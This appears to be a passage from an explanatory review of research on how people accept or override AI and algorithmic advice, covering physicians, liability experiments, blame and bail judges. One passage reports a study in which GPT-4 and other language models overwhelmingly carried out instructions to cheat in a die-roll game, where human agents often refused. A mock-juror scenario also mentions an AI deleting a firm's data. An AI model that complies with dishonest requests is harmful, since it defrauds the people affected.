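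The physicians' accuracy across the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. After seeing the AI's advice, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Their RAIR was 64.3% and their RSR was 64.6%, as reported earlier.

The citations made a large difference to both rates:

| Did the physician think a citation supported the AI? | Switched when the AI was right and she was wrong | Held firm when the AI was wrong and she was right |
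|---|---|---|
| Yes | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| No | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who saw no support for the AI's wrong answer almost always resisted it. When they thought a citation supported it, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a cited passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and that physicians weren't reliably telling the difference. Citations are supposed to make answers easier to check, but physicians here seem to have sometimes relied on them instead of checking.

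The drop from 92% to 34.8% is the study's most alarming result, but also one of its least certain, because it is based on 48 decisions. The 34.8% comes from only 23 cases in the supported group, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. The physicians also rated the citations after seeing the AI's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have rated them more generously. An experiment that randomly assigned good and bad citations could settle this.

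The physicians erred more often by distrusting the AI than by trusting it too much. They wrongly rejected 61 of its correct answers and gave in to 17 incorrect ones. In six other cases, a physician abandoned a right answer even though the AI had agreed with her, and the counts don't explain why. The same figures imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so a physician who always copied it would have beaten the average physician who used her own judgment. Even when the physician saw no supporting citation, the AI was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements where one of the two was right.

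The two kinds of error may not be equally bad. Rejecting a correction leaves the patient where she would have been without the AI, while abandoning a right answer leaves her worse off. But on these questions, under-reliance is the larger problem unless following bad advice is more than three times as harmful as rejecting good advice.

The AI was also weaker than it could have been. Chanda and colleagues used Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model, because a clinic could run it on its own computers. The same system scored 93.0% with OpenAI's GPT-5, which is no longer a leading model, on the larger set of questions from which they drew the study's sample. A better AI would give less bad advice, but physicians would gain only if they took the good advice. With an AI that was never wrong, these physicians would have scored about 90% if they still accepted only 64.3% of its corrections.

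The study had no group that answered twice without AI, or that answered with an ordinary search tool, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

### When visible evidence persuades

Citations also impressed the physicians in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, June 2026). Three physicians reviewed 315 cases, comparing an "agentic" version of OpenAI's o3, which searches the literature, examines images and runs clinical calculators while it works, with o3 without these tools and the older GPT-4o. They preferred the agentic version's reasoning in 265 cases (84%), most often because it cited literature or guidelines (119 cases).

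The physicians also ranked the three final answers for each case. Yan and colleagues count ranking a wrong answer first as over-reliance and ranking a right answer second or third as aversion. The denominators below are calculated from their percentages.

| AI | Wrong answers ranked first | Right answers not ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| o3 with tools | 49 of about 205 (23.9%) | 5 of about 110 (4.6%) |
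| o3 without tools | 67 of about 245 (27.4%) | 37 of about 70 (52.9%) |

The ranking makes it hard to tell whether the 52.9% reflects severe aversion. If both versions of o3 gave the right answer, at least one of them had to miss first place, and that was counted as aversion. If all three answers were wrong, one still had to come first, and that was counted as over-reliance. Nobody in the study accepted or refused advice about a decision of their own. The 4.6% rests on five cases, and all the ratings came from three people.

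The ranking does suggest that the physicians could often recognize a good answer. They put the agentic version first in about 95% of the cases where it was right and 24% of those where it was wrong. The AI tested was also weak by current standards. Its answers dated from June 2025, and even the agentic version was right in only 35% of the cases that required interpreting medical images.

Teaching physicians about AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect them from its errors. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which flawed suggestions from a language model made physicians less accurate despite their AI-literacy training. Explanations of the AI's reasoning also have a mixed record. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't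 remove the effect.

More specific information about where an AI fails may work better. Behzad and colleagues had 272 lay people predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year, most of them with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw how confident the AI was in each prediction, and others saw how often it had been right about similar people. Both groups became better at telling when to trust it, the second slightly more than the first. These signals helped even though the researchers had made them misleading for half of the AI's errors. It is unclear whether they would help a physician with a difficult diagnosis, since someone would first have to know how the AI performs on similar patients.

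### Whether the pair beats the better partner

Whether AI "helps" depends on the comparison. A physician with AI can do better than she did alone and still do worse than the AI alone, as happened in the dermatology study. Her improvement is a reason to give her the AI, but if the AI does better without her, there is also reason to ask what her approval adds.

An early randomized trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 while others used conventional resources. According to Bokov and colleagues, access didn't significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did very well alone. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the trial is a poor measure of current AI, but it still illustrates how a capable system can fail to improve its users' performance.

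Later trials were more encouraging. When Goh's team tested patient management decisions, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. Everett and colleagues (2026) compared getting the AI's opinion first with using it as a second opinion, and both approaches improved diagnosis over conventional resources. Adding a physician did not automatically produce better results than the AI alone in either trial.

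Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found much the same beyond medicine in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise. Combinations tended to gain when the person alone was better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at spotting bad advice about it.

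Reviews from 2026 partly update this for medicine. Bokov and colleagues report that clinicians with language models outperform clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis, but that the benefit varies widely and the studies carry substantial risks of bias. These reviews support giving clinicians the tools, but they don't overturn the older finding, because beating an unaided clinician is easier than beating whichever is better alone, the clinician or the model.

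People who keep the final decision instead of delegating it to the AI do catch some of its mistakes, but in several of these experiments they also rejected enough correct answers to cancel the benefit. In the dermatology study, they rejected so many correct answers that their final decisions were less accurate than the AI's own answers.

### Advice that doesn't always come

Part of the problem may be the effort of considering so much advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested an AI that sometimes declines to answer. In October, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions online. One group got advice every time. The other saw "No advice available" on two randomly chosen tasks among the middle four. Both groups then got advice on the last two tasks.

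The results depended on how people rated their own financial skill. Among the 115 who rated themselves highest, 38.2% of final answers switched to the AI's recommendation in the group that always got advice, compared with 53.3% in the group that sometimes didn't. Among everyone else, the figures were 73.4% and 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers call the 115 people experts, but they were members of the public who rated their own skill highly and didn't have to be financial professionals.

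Wolczynski and colleagues found that self-rated experts became less willing to accept an AI's advice over repeated tasks when the AI always gave it. The advice was always sound, so the experts weren't reacting to mistakes. The researchers attribute the decline to the effort of reconciling each recommendation with one's own view. If that is right, people can become reluctant to use an AI because checking it is tiring, even if it never errs.

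Another possible explanation is that the researchers had told the second group that the AI would speak when its input was likely to be beneficial. Participants who believed this had good reason to take the remaining advice more seriously, although it was in fact no better. Higher acceptance also wasn't always an improvement, because each question had two equally good options and the AI often recommended the one the participant hadn't picked. Exploratory results suggest that the self-rated experts did become more accurate, but this needs to be tested separately.

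### What a vignette leaves out

Most of these experiments used vignettes, which are short written cases with a known answer. Physicians had to choose an answer from the information on the screen and couldn't examine the patient, order another test or see whether the treatment worked. In practice, a doctor who disagrees with an AI can often find out more, which makes the disagreement useful even when the doctor is wrong.

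The dermatologists couldn't be sued over their answers and risked nothing by changing them, but they still turned down 61 corrections, so fear of liability can't be the only cause of under-reliance. The experiments don't measure how much liability adds to it. A doctor who readily switches in an online quiz might refuse to do so when the patient's record will show that she overruled her own diagnosis on a machine's advice. Or she might be more afraid of a record showing that she ignored the machine.

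Feedback was unrealistic too. The dermatology and finance studies never told participants whether they or the AI had been right, while Dietvorst and colleagues revealed the correct answer right after each practice forecast. Doctors usually learn how some of their patients fared, often months later. The sessions were also short, all lasting about half an hour or less. In that time the dermatologists saw an average of two wrong AI answers each, whereas a doctor whose AI errs in 1% of cases might review a hundred cases before seeing one. By then she might have learned where the tool is weak, or stopped reading its answers closely.

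## Blame, liability and the demand for a responsible person

In the cost model, fear of blame can lead a principal to keep a decision from an AI when she expects a heavier penalty for the AI's mistake than for her own. Several teams have tried to measure such penalties by asking members of the public to act as jurors. When a doctor had received advice from an AI and a patient was harmed, the jurors tended to blame the doctor more for rejecting the advice than for following it.

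In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose treatment had harmed a woman with ovarian cancer. They excluded about a third for failing comprehension checks. An AI had recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and the physician had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means less risk of liability. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the study with new US participants and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries.

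| AI's recommendation and physician's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

US adults surveyed in 2020 rated a physician who gave five times the usual dose on an AI's advice slightly more favorably than one who gave the usual dose against the AI's advice. Legal scholars had warned that the law would punish physicians who followed an AI away from standard care. In the three later samples, the two ratings were statistically equivalent. Participants in every sample rated physicians lower for rejecting an AI's standard advice than for accepting it, though the gap among US adults was 0.71 points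 in 2023, compared with 1.90 in 2020.

The patient was harmed in every version of the story, and the AI's advice was wrong when the physician accepted it and right when she rejected it. Participants may have been punishing her for ignoring a correct answer, whatever its source. The risk to the physician is real, because a plaintiff's lawyer would point out the same thing, but the result doesn't show that jurors favor AI as such.

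### The same mistake with and without an AI

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested whether people judge a doctor's mistake differently depending on what an AI found. Garris (2025) reports in *Fault Lines* that more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed in one case and a chest abnormality in another. In the brain case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, compared with half when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had caught it. Bernstein calls this increase an "AI penalty". He suspects that people think of AI as magic that gets everything right, and telling participants about its error rates made them more lenient toward the radiologist. Among those who read that the AI had also missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third when they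 learned how often its all-clears were wrong.

An AI can reduce a radiologist's total liability even if it raises the penalty for each mistake, because it also prevents mistakes. Suppose a radiologist working alone would miss ten bleeds, every patient sues, and real juries decide as Bernstein's participants did. She loses about 5.6 cases. If an AI flags eight of the ten bleeds and she accepts five of the flags, she misses three bleeds that the AI caught and two that it also missed, and loses about 3.25 cases. If she ignores all eight flags, she loses about seven. She loses fewer cases than she would alone as long as she accepts at least two flags. Fear of lawsuits therefore gives her little reason to refuse the tool, but a strong reason to agree with it.

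When a radiologist correctly dismisses an AI's false alarm, nobody sues, so jurors see only the dismissals that went wrong. They also never see the harm done when a radiologist agrees with a false alarm. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this leads to unnecessary scans, tests and anxiety for patients.

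*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that a clinician may be liable for misdiagnosis if she follows an AI's wrong recommendation, and for disregarding available information if she rejects a right one. Using AI isn't yet customary and failing to use it isn't yet negligent, but *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* says this could change as accurate tools become part of standard care. Liability may even extend to AI that the doctor never used. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) argues that US malpractice law may require clinicians to ask whether patients have been taking prescribing advice from a chatbot. Physicians understandably ask for clear liability rules.

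The same review cites a September 2026 article by Sokol, who reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Until courts decide more such cases, the best available evidence comes from experiments with mock jurors, who have judged only doctors who consulted an AI. None of the experiments involved a hospital that let software send a patient home without a doctor looking at the case. They therefore measure the pressure on a doctor to agree with an AI, but not how a jury would treat a person or institution that had delegated the decision to one.

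### What colleagues think

Using AI at all can also damage a doctor's reputation among colleagues. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins read about a physician treating a patient with diabetes. They rated the physician's clinical skill at 5.93 out of 7 when the story left AI out, 4.99 when the physician used AI to verify a decision, and 3.79 when the physician used it as the main tool for making the decision. Ratings of overall competence fell by about as much. Nothing went wrong for the patient in these stories, and the same clinicians rated generative AI as somewhat useful for making accurate assessments.

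Some of this penalty may be a sensible inference, since a physician who needs a chatbot to choose a diabetes drug may know less about diabetes, and the raters had little else to judge by. The lower rating for using AI only for verification is harder to defend, because checking one's own decision is good practice. The penalty matters because physicians depend on each other for referrals. The survey reached only people who chose to answer an email, and it dates from August 2024, so attitudes may have softened since.

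The public reacts similarly. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 US adults rated physicians as less competent, trustworthy and empathic if they used AI, even for administrative work. A doctor who worries about both colleagues and juries therefore has reason to consult an AI, follow its advice and present the decision as her own, which an observer could easily mistake for reluctance to use AI.

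### Delegating to escape blame

Accountability could also encourage delegation, if people expect to share the guilt with a machine. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a game in which people privately saw ten die rolls and earned a cent for each point they reported. Participants who reported the rolls themselves were honest about 95% of the time. Others had to let a machine report for them, and their honesty varied with how they instructed it. About 75% asked for honest reports when they had to specify what the machine should report for each roll, and about half did when they picked examples for it to learn from. When they only had to set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy.

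The dial let people profit from cheating without spelling out a lie. In a second study, with 801 people, Köbis and colleagues made delegation optional and predicted that more people would delegate when the instructions could be vague, but about half delegated whichever method they had. So deniability strongly affected what people asked the machine to do, but there was no sign that it made them more likely to delegate.

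In a further experiment comparing machines with human agents, Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people writing instructions in ordinary language asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. But about half of the human agents refused to cheat fully, even though they were paid to comply, while GPT-4 and three other language models, all now old, overwhelmingly did as instructed. A person may refuse an order that nobody should carry out, and this is a reason to keep people in the chain that has little to do with accuracy. The reason is weaker if newer models refuse more reliably.

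Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found no drop in generosity when people handed decisions to a language model, and cooperation increased in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. Vagueness seems to matter more than the machine itself. In the laboratory experiment in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025), people cheated more when a machine checked their reports than when a human did, but only if the rules for checking were unclear. Nobody could expose the cheats in Köbis's game, so it measures what people can justify to themselves and is weaker evidence about an executive who expects to face a board.

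### The moral crumple zone

Someone who stays in charge of an AI may be blamed for things she couldn't control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and in an automated system the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The doctor who clicks "approve" on two hundred outputs an hour can't catch many errors at that speed, but her name is on all of them. In the cost model's terms, her employer pays for checking and gets very little of it, while she takes on most of the penalty.

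However, people sometimes blame an AI more than the person using it. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants gave an AI an average of 78 points of blame and its user 45. But an AI can't pay damages or lose a license, so the question in court is who else is liable.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 people to divide fault for accidents such as an AI deleting a firm's data. Participants first split the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. Then they learned that an AI isn't a legal person, and split the fault again without it. About 36% of participants had put some blame on the AI in at least one scenario. In 71 of the 97 judgments that blamed the AI, participants moved some of its share to the user,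 the victim or both, rather than all of it to the company. One participant had given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, that participant lowered the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

That participant was unusual. Most of the shift came from people raising everyone's share in proportion, which is natural when one party drops out. Only 26 of 95 judgments moved more blame to users or victims than proportional scaling would. The study gives the crumple zone moderate support, but its users were prompting an AI, so it doesn't directly show how much blame would fall on a radiologist whose job is to supervise one.

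### Whether a person has to answer

Even if an AI were more accurate and juries treated everyone fairly, some people would still want a human to decide. "There has to be a physician behind it," one patient said in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. The physicians in that study agreed that they were responsible, but pointed out they don't control how the tools work.

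The philosopher Andreas Matthias called the underlying problem a *responsibility gap* in 2004. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns as it operates may do things that neither could have foreseen. It would be unfair to blame them and pointless to blame the machine, so nobody is responsible for the harm.

The obvious reply is that a company can answer for its AI. The law already makes people answer for things they didn't control, such as their employees' negligence. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for the combined 64%. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care,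 on the theory that it can insure against the risk and spread the cost over its customers. The European Union will apply strict liability to AI products released from December 9, 2026. No US jurisdiction has enacted such a rule for AI, so in the US the reply depends largely on changes to the law.

A company that pays compensation closes the financial part of the gap, often better than an individual could, provided it is solvent or an insurer will cover the claim. But a grieving family may want a person to admit fault and feel remorse more than they want money, and the payment doesn't give them that. A doctor who had no real control over the decision can't honestly give them that either. If Matthias is right about control, having a person sign off on the machine's output gives the family a scapegoat.

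People affected by a decision may also have a claim to reasons. An applicant refused a loan can't tell a mistake from a fair refusal unless someone explains it. A company representative could do that, but an AI's stated explanation may not be what produced its output. Human decisions have a similar problem. Hill describes an analyst's careful report that passes through an AI summary and a manager's briefing before an executive approves the recommendation. Each step can be done competently and still drop a caveat, which leaves the executive unable to give the real grounds for her own decision. The claim to reasons therefore supports keeping a good record of the grounds for a decision, whether a person or an AI makes it.

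*Appeal* requires someone with the power to change the result, but that person needn't have made the original decision. A bank could let an AI decide every loan application and have people hear the appeals. This protects applicants because they know they have been refused. If software wrongly tells a patient that her mole is benign, she has no reason to appeal, so the case for having a doctor examine it first depends on error rates.

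The argument from *legitimate authority* withstands the reply best. A prison sentence binds the defendant because a judge with lawful authority imposed it, and a stranger who worked out a fairer sentence would have no right to enforce it. An insurer can compensate someone for wrongful imprisonment but can't supply the right to imprison her. The same reasoning applies to elected officials and to patients making decisions about their own bodies. It applies much less to a radiologist reading a scan, whose authority comes mostly from skill. Even for public decisions the argument isn't absolute, since a legislature could authorize an automated system, and people would disagree about whether that made its decisions legitimate.

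### When responsibility improves the decision

The case for an answerable person would be stronger if being answerable made people decide better. Liu and Wu (2026) tested this in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, with 96 physicians in four groups of 24. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and could then revise the diagnosis. The groups differed only in what the researchers told them about responsibility.

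Physicians who read that they bore full responsibility got 59.6% of the final diagnoses right, about the same as the control group's 59.2%. Those who read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got 49.6% right, though that drop could be due to chance. Their confidence also matched their accuracy much less well. Physicians who were reminded of their responsibility specifically when they and the AI disagreed did best, at 71.7%.

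This experiment is also the closest to a direct test of the accountability explanation, because responsibility changed while the source of the advice stayed the same. Physicians in the shared and reminder groups revised their answers more after seeing the AI's advice than those in the other two groups. So responsibility does affect reliance, but more reliance came with better diagnoses in one group and possibly worse ones in the other. The groups were small, and nobody faced a real lawsuit. The reminder may also have worked simply by making physicians look again at the right moment. A similar prompt that didn't mention responsibility could test this.

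A useful test of a safeguard is whether it would be worth having if nobody could sue. An extra scan fails this test if a radiologist orders it only because an AI raised an alarm she is sure is false, since the scan protects her but burdens the patient. Having her read each image before she sees the AI's answer is a less clear case. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a 2026 follow-up by Bernstein's team, 74.7% of 142 mock jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's correct warning. When she had also read it beforehand, 52.9% of another 140 did. She missed the bleed and the patient suffered the same brain damage in both cases, so the extra reading helped only the radiologist here. In practice, it might also help patients, because she would form her own view before the AI could influence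 it.

Some liability rules both reward people for checking an AI's recommendations and punish them for disagreeing with it. At a Shenzhen hospital described in *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward*, the developers are liable for proven design flaws, and a clinician is liable for harm if she skips the required verification, which gives her a reason to check. But she is also liable if she overrides a recommendation that turns out to have been correct, and the rule makes no exception for a clinician who checked carefully and had good grounds. She can't know in advance which recommendations are correct, so her safest response is to override fewer of them, even though some of those she accepts will be wrong.

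## Field studies of people overruling algorithms

Rules like the one in Shenzhen do more harm if experts usually have good reasons for overriding an AI. Whether their reasons are good is also the best test of bias. An expert who overrides an algorithm because she has information it lacks should get better results than the algorithm would have. If her results are worse, then even if her reasons sound good, she is overriding it too often or in the wrong cases.

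Most of the field evidence is about prediction tools older than today's language models, such as risk scores, job tests and image classifiers. It is more useful for understanding how experts treat an algorithm's advice than for judging current AI.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

If a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm would have released before trial, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved if released. Because of this *selective-labels problem*, the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample (*The Selective Labels Problem*).

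This can make an algorithm look better than it is. Suppose that judges jail some defendants with low risk scores because they have threatened a witness, which the score doesn't take into account. The low-scoring defendants who remain free will commit crimes at a lower rate than the whole low-scoring group would have if released. A researcher who looks only at those who remain free will credit the algorithm with a difference that is due to the judges.

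Some judges release nearly everyone. When cases are assigned at random, these lenient judges see the same mix of defendants as strict ones, so researchers can use the lenient judges' cases to see what happens when people a strict judge would have jailed go free.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used this kind of variation to compare bail judges with an algorithm. In one simulation, using the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures suggest that the algorithm predicted much better than judges working alone. They don't measure what a judge adds when she sees the algorithm's recommendation and can overrule it.

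### Bail judges who could overrule the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judge received a report on each defendant with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The scores came from a simple formula that added up points for facts such as age and previous convictions. Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

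A judge might override the algorithm only because she is more lenient than its designers, which is a difference in values rather than a mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they compared how often those defendants missed a court date or were arrested again with how often the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have done so.

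To estimate how often the low-scoring group would have misbehaved if everyone in it had been released, they looked at its misconduct rate under judges who released most or all of its members, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They estimated a misconduct rate of 13.8% for the defendants whom the algorithm would release and 14.7% for all defendants.

At the same release rate, the misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than among those the algorithm would have released. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. About 69% did worse than random selection would have, though that estimate is uncertain (standard error of 14 points). These figures describe each judge's overall performance, so a judge who did worse than the algorithm may still have been right to overrule it in many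 individual cases.

Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% misbehaved, compared with the 14.7% expected if everyone had been released. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the city could have released about 1,950 more people a year with a lower misconduct rate. But that rate counts only released defendants. If everyone had been released, the total would have risen from about 13 incidents per 100 defendants, jailed or released, to about 15, so officials who cared only about the number of incidents would still have had a reason to jail some people.

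The judges also had little opportunity to learn information that the algorithm lacked. They usually decided from the report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes and included no questions for the defendant. A doctor who examines a patient learns far more, so we can't assume that 90% of doctors' overrides are bad too. But the algorithm was crude. When Angelova and colleagues substituted a more sophisticated machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95%.

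### Hiring managers and job tests

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found a similar pattern at 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. An early version of the paper covers 131 locations, which adopted the test at different times, and reports that workers hired with it stayed about 15% longer. Managers could still hire someone with a worse score over someone with a better one. Among managers with similar applicants, those who did this more often hired people who left sooner.

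If managers made exceptions mainly because they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions should have done at least as well as the others. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers sometimes have information the test lacks but are sometimes biased or mistaken. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on bail judges, because applicants weren't randomly assigned to managers. A workplace going through a bad period might lose workers faster and also lose its best applicants to other employers, which would force its manager to make exceptions.

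Results in other fields are mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and others of doctors treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which measurable differences between patients did not justify most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines. They also cite a 2022 study by Finkelstein and others, which found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. In child welfare, caseworkers' overrides may improve accuracy and reduce racial disparities.

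### People with more than one goal

These comparisons may be unfair to people because they measure only the outcome the algorithm predicts. Decisions that look like prediction errors may serve goals that nobody measured. A manager might hire an unusually productive worker even if he won't stay long, and a judge might worry much more about violence than about missed court dates.

Bail is a good place to check whether people overrule algorithms to pursue other goals, because the law in the city Angelova and colleagues studied allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only new arrests for violent crimes. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. About a third of judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among equally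 risky defendants, but these tended to be the more accurate judges, so the others weren't giving up accuracy for racial fairness. In simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, every category of crime could also fall while racial disparities shrank. In hiring, Hoffman and colleagues looked at hourly output at some of the firms and thought it unlikely that managers were giving up longer tenure to get more productive workers.

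Judges may also want to protect themselves from blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation, and found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to a change in the consequences for the judge, who can, for example, point to the algorithm's recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime. Some decisions to follow or override an algorithm therefore have more to do with accountability than with estimated risk.

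The objection is much stronger where the decider has several legitimate goals. Angelova and colleagues note that judges may weigh several aims at sentencing, while algorithms often predict outcomes relevant to only some of them, and that college admissions raise the same difficulty. So does an executive's choice of strategy. The study's method can't show that such people override badly, but having other goals doesn't show that they override well. A principal who relies on this defense should therefore be able to say what the goals are and how the overrides serve them.

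### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

Bail and hiring data show that people often override algorithms badly, but not what goes wrong in their reasoning. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied this in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists reading past patients' chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists saw the probability of disease estimated by an AI, an image classifier from 2019, and sometimes they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. To avoid the selective-labels problem, the researchers had five experienced chest specialists read every case and used their average opinion as the correct answer.

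The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The clinical history made radiologists more accurate, so they had useful knowledge that the AI lacked. An ideal combination of radiologist and AI would have beaten 86% of the radiologists. But showing radiologists the AI's estimates didn't improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and fell when the AI was unsure.

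Agarwal and colleagues identify two errors. The first is giving the AI too little weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, and the AI provides independent evidence that is ten times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. By Bayes' rule, she should raise her estimate to 71%. The weights that best fit the radiologists' behavior were 0.26 on the AI's evidence and 0.88 on their own, when both should be 1. With those weights, she would raise her estimate to only about 35%.

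The second error is treating the AI's evidence as independent when it isn't. The radiologist and the AI are looking at the same X-ray, so an AI estimate of 40% may reflect a faint shadow that she has already noticed and judged probably harmless. If she raises her estimate in response, she counts the shadow twice. In 22.5% of readings, treating the AI's estimate as independent evidence would have moved the radiologist in the wrong direction. This error can make a radiologist worse than she was without the AI, whereas underweighting alone only wastes some of the benefit of good advice.

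Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong. The researchers had checked this in case radiologists would only raise their estimates, perhaps for fear of liability for a missed disease. But these were old cases and nobody could sue, so the result doesn't rule out such fears in a hospital.

These errors weaken the case for the usual arrangement, in which a doctor reviews the AI's output. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI for one finding, a cloudy area in the lung, assuming a radiologist's reading costs $10. If missing a case costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost all cases alone. Even if a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should be involved in only 51% of cases, and in most of those they shouldn't see the AI's estimate. In the cost model, checking the AI's work looked best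 because the checker was assumed to catch most of its errors, but these radiologists often did better when they and the AI worked on separate cases.

### An AI that interviews but doesn't hire

A principal can also delegate only some stages of a decision. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with a recruitment firm that hires customer service workers in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the firm randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

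The firm had the AI conduct the interviews, including the follow-up questions. A human recruiter then reviewed every interview and a separate test of language and analytical skills, scored the interview, and decided whether to make an offer. The AI told applicants this at the start of the call.

Applicants interviewed by the AI received offers 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for those interviewed by a person. They were also more likely to start the job and to stay for at least a month. The firm's recruiters had expected otherwise. Jabarian and Henkel surveyed 173 of them after the experiment, most of whom had evaluated AI-led interviews, and asked them to predict the results:

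| Outcome with AI interviews | Expected it to be lower | Expected no difference | Expected it to be higher | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job offers | 36% | 49% | 15% | 12% higher |
| Still employed after a month | 48% | 39% | 13% | 17% higher |

Many of these recruiters were wrong about AI in their own line of work, though most had direct experience with it. Their pessimism didn't stop the firm from delegating the interviews, because that wasn't their decision.

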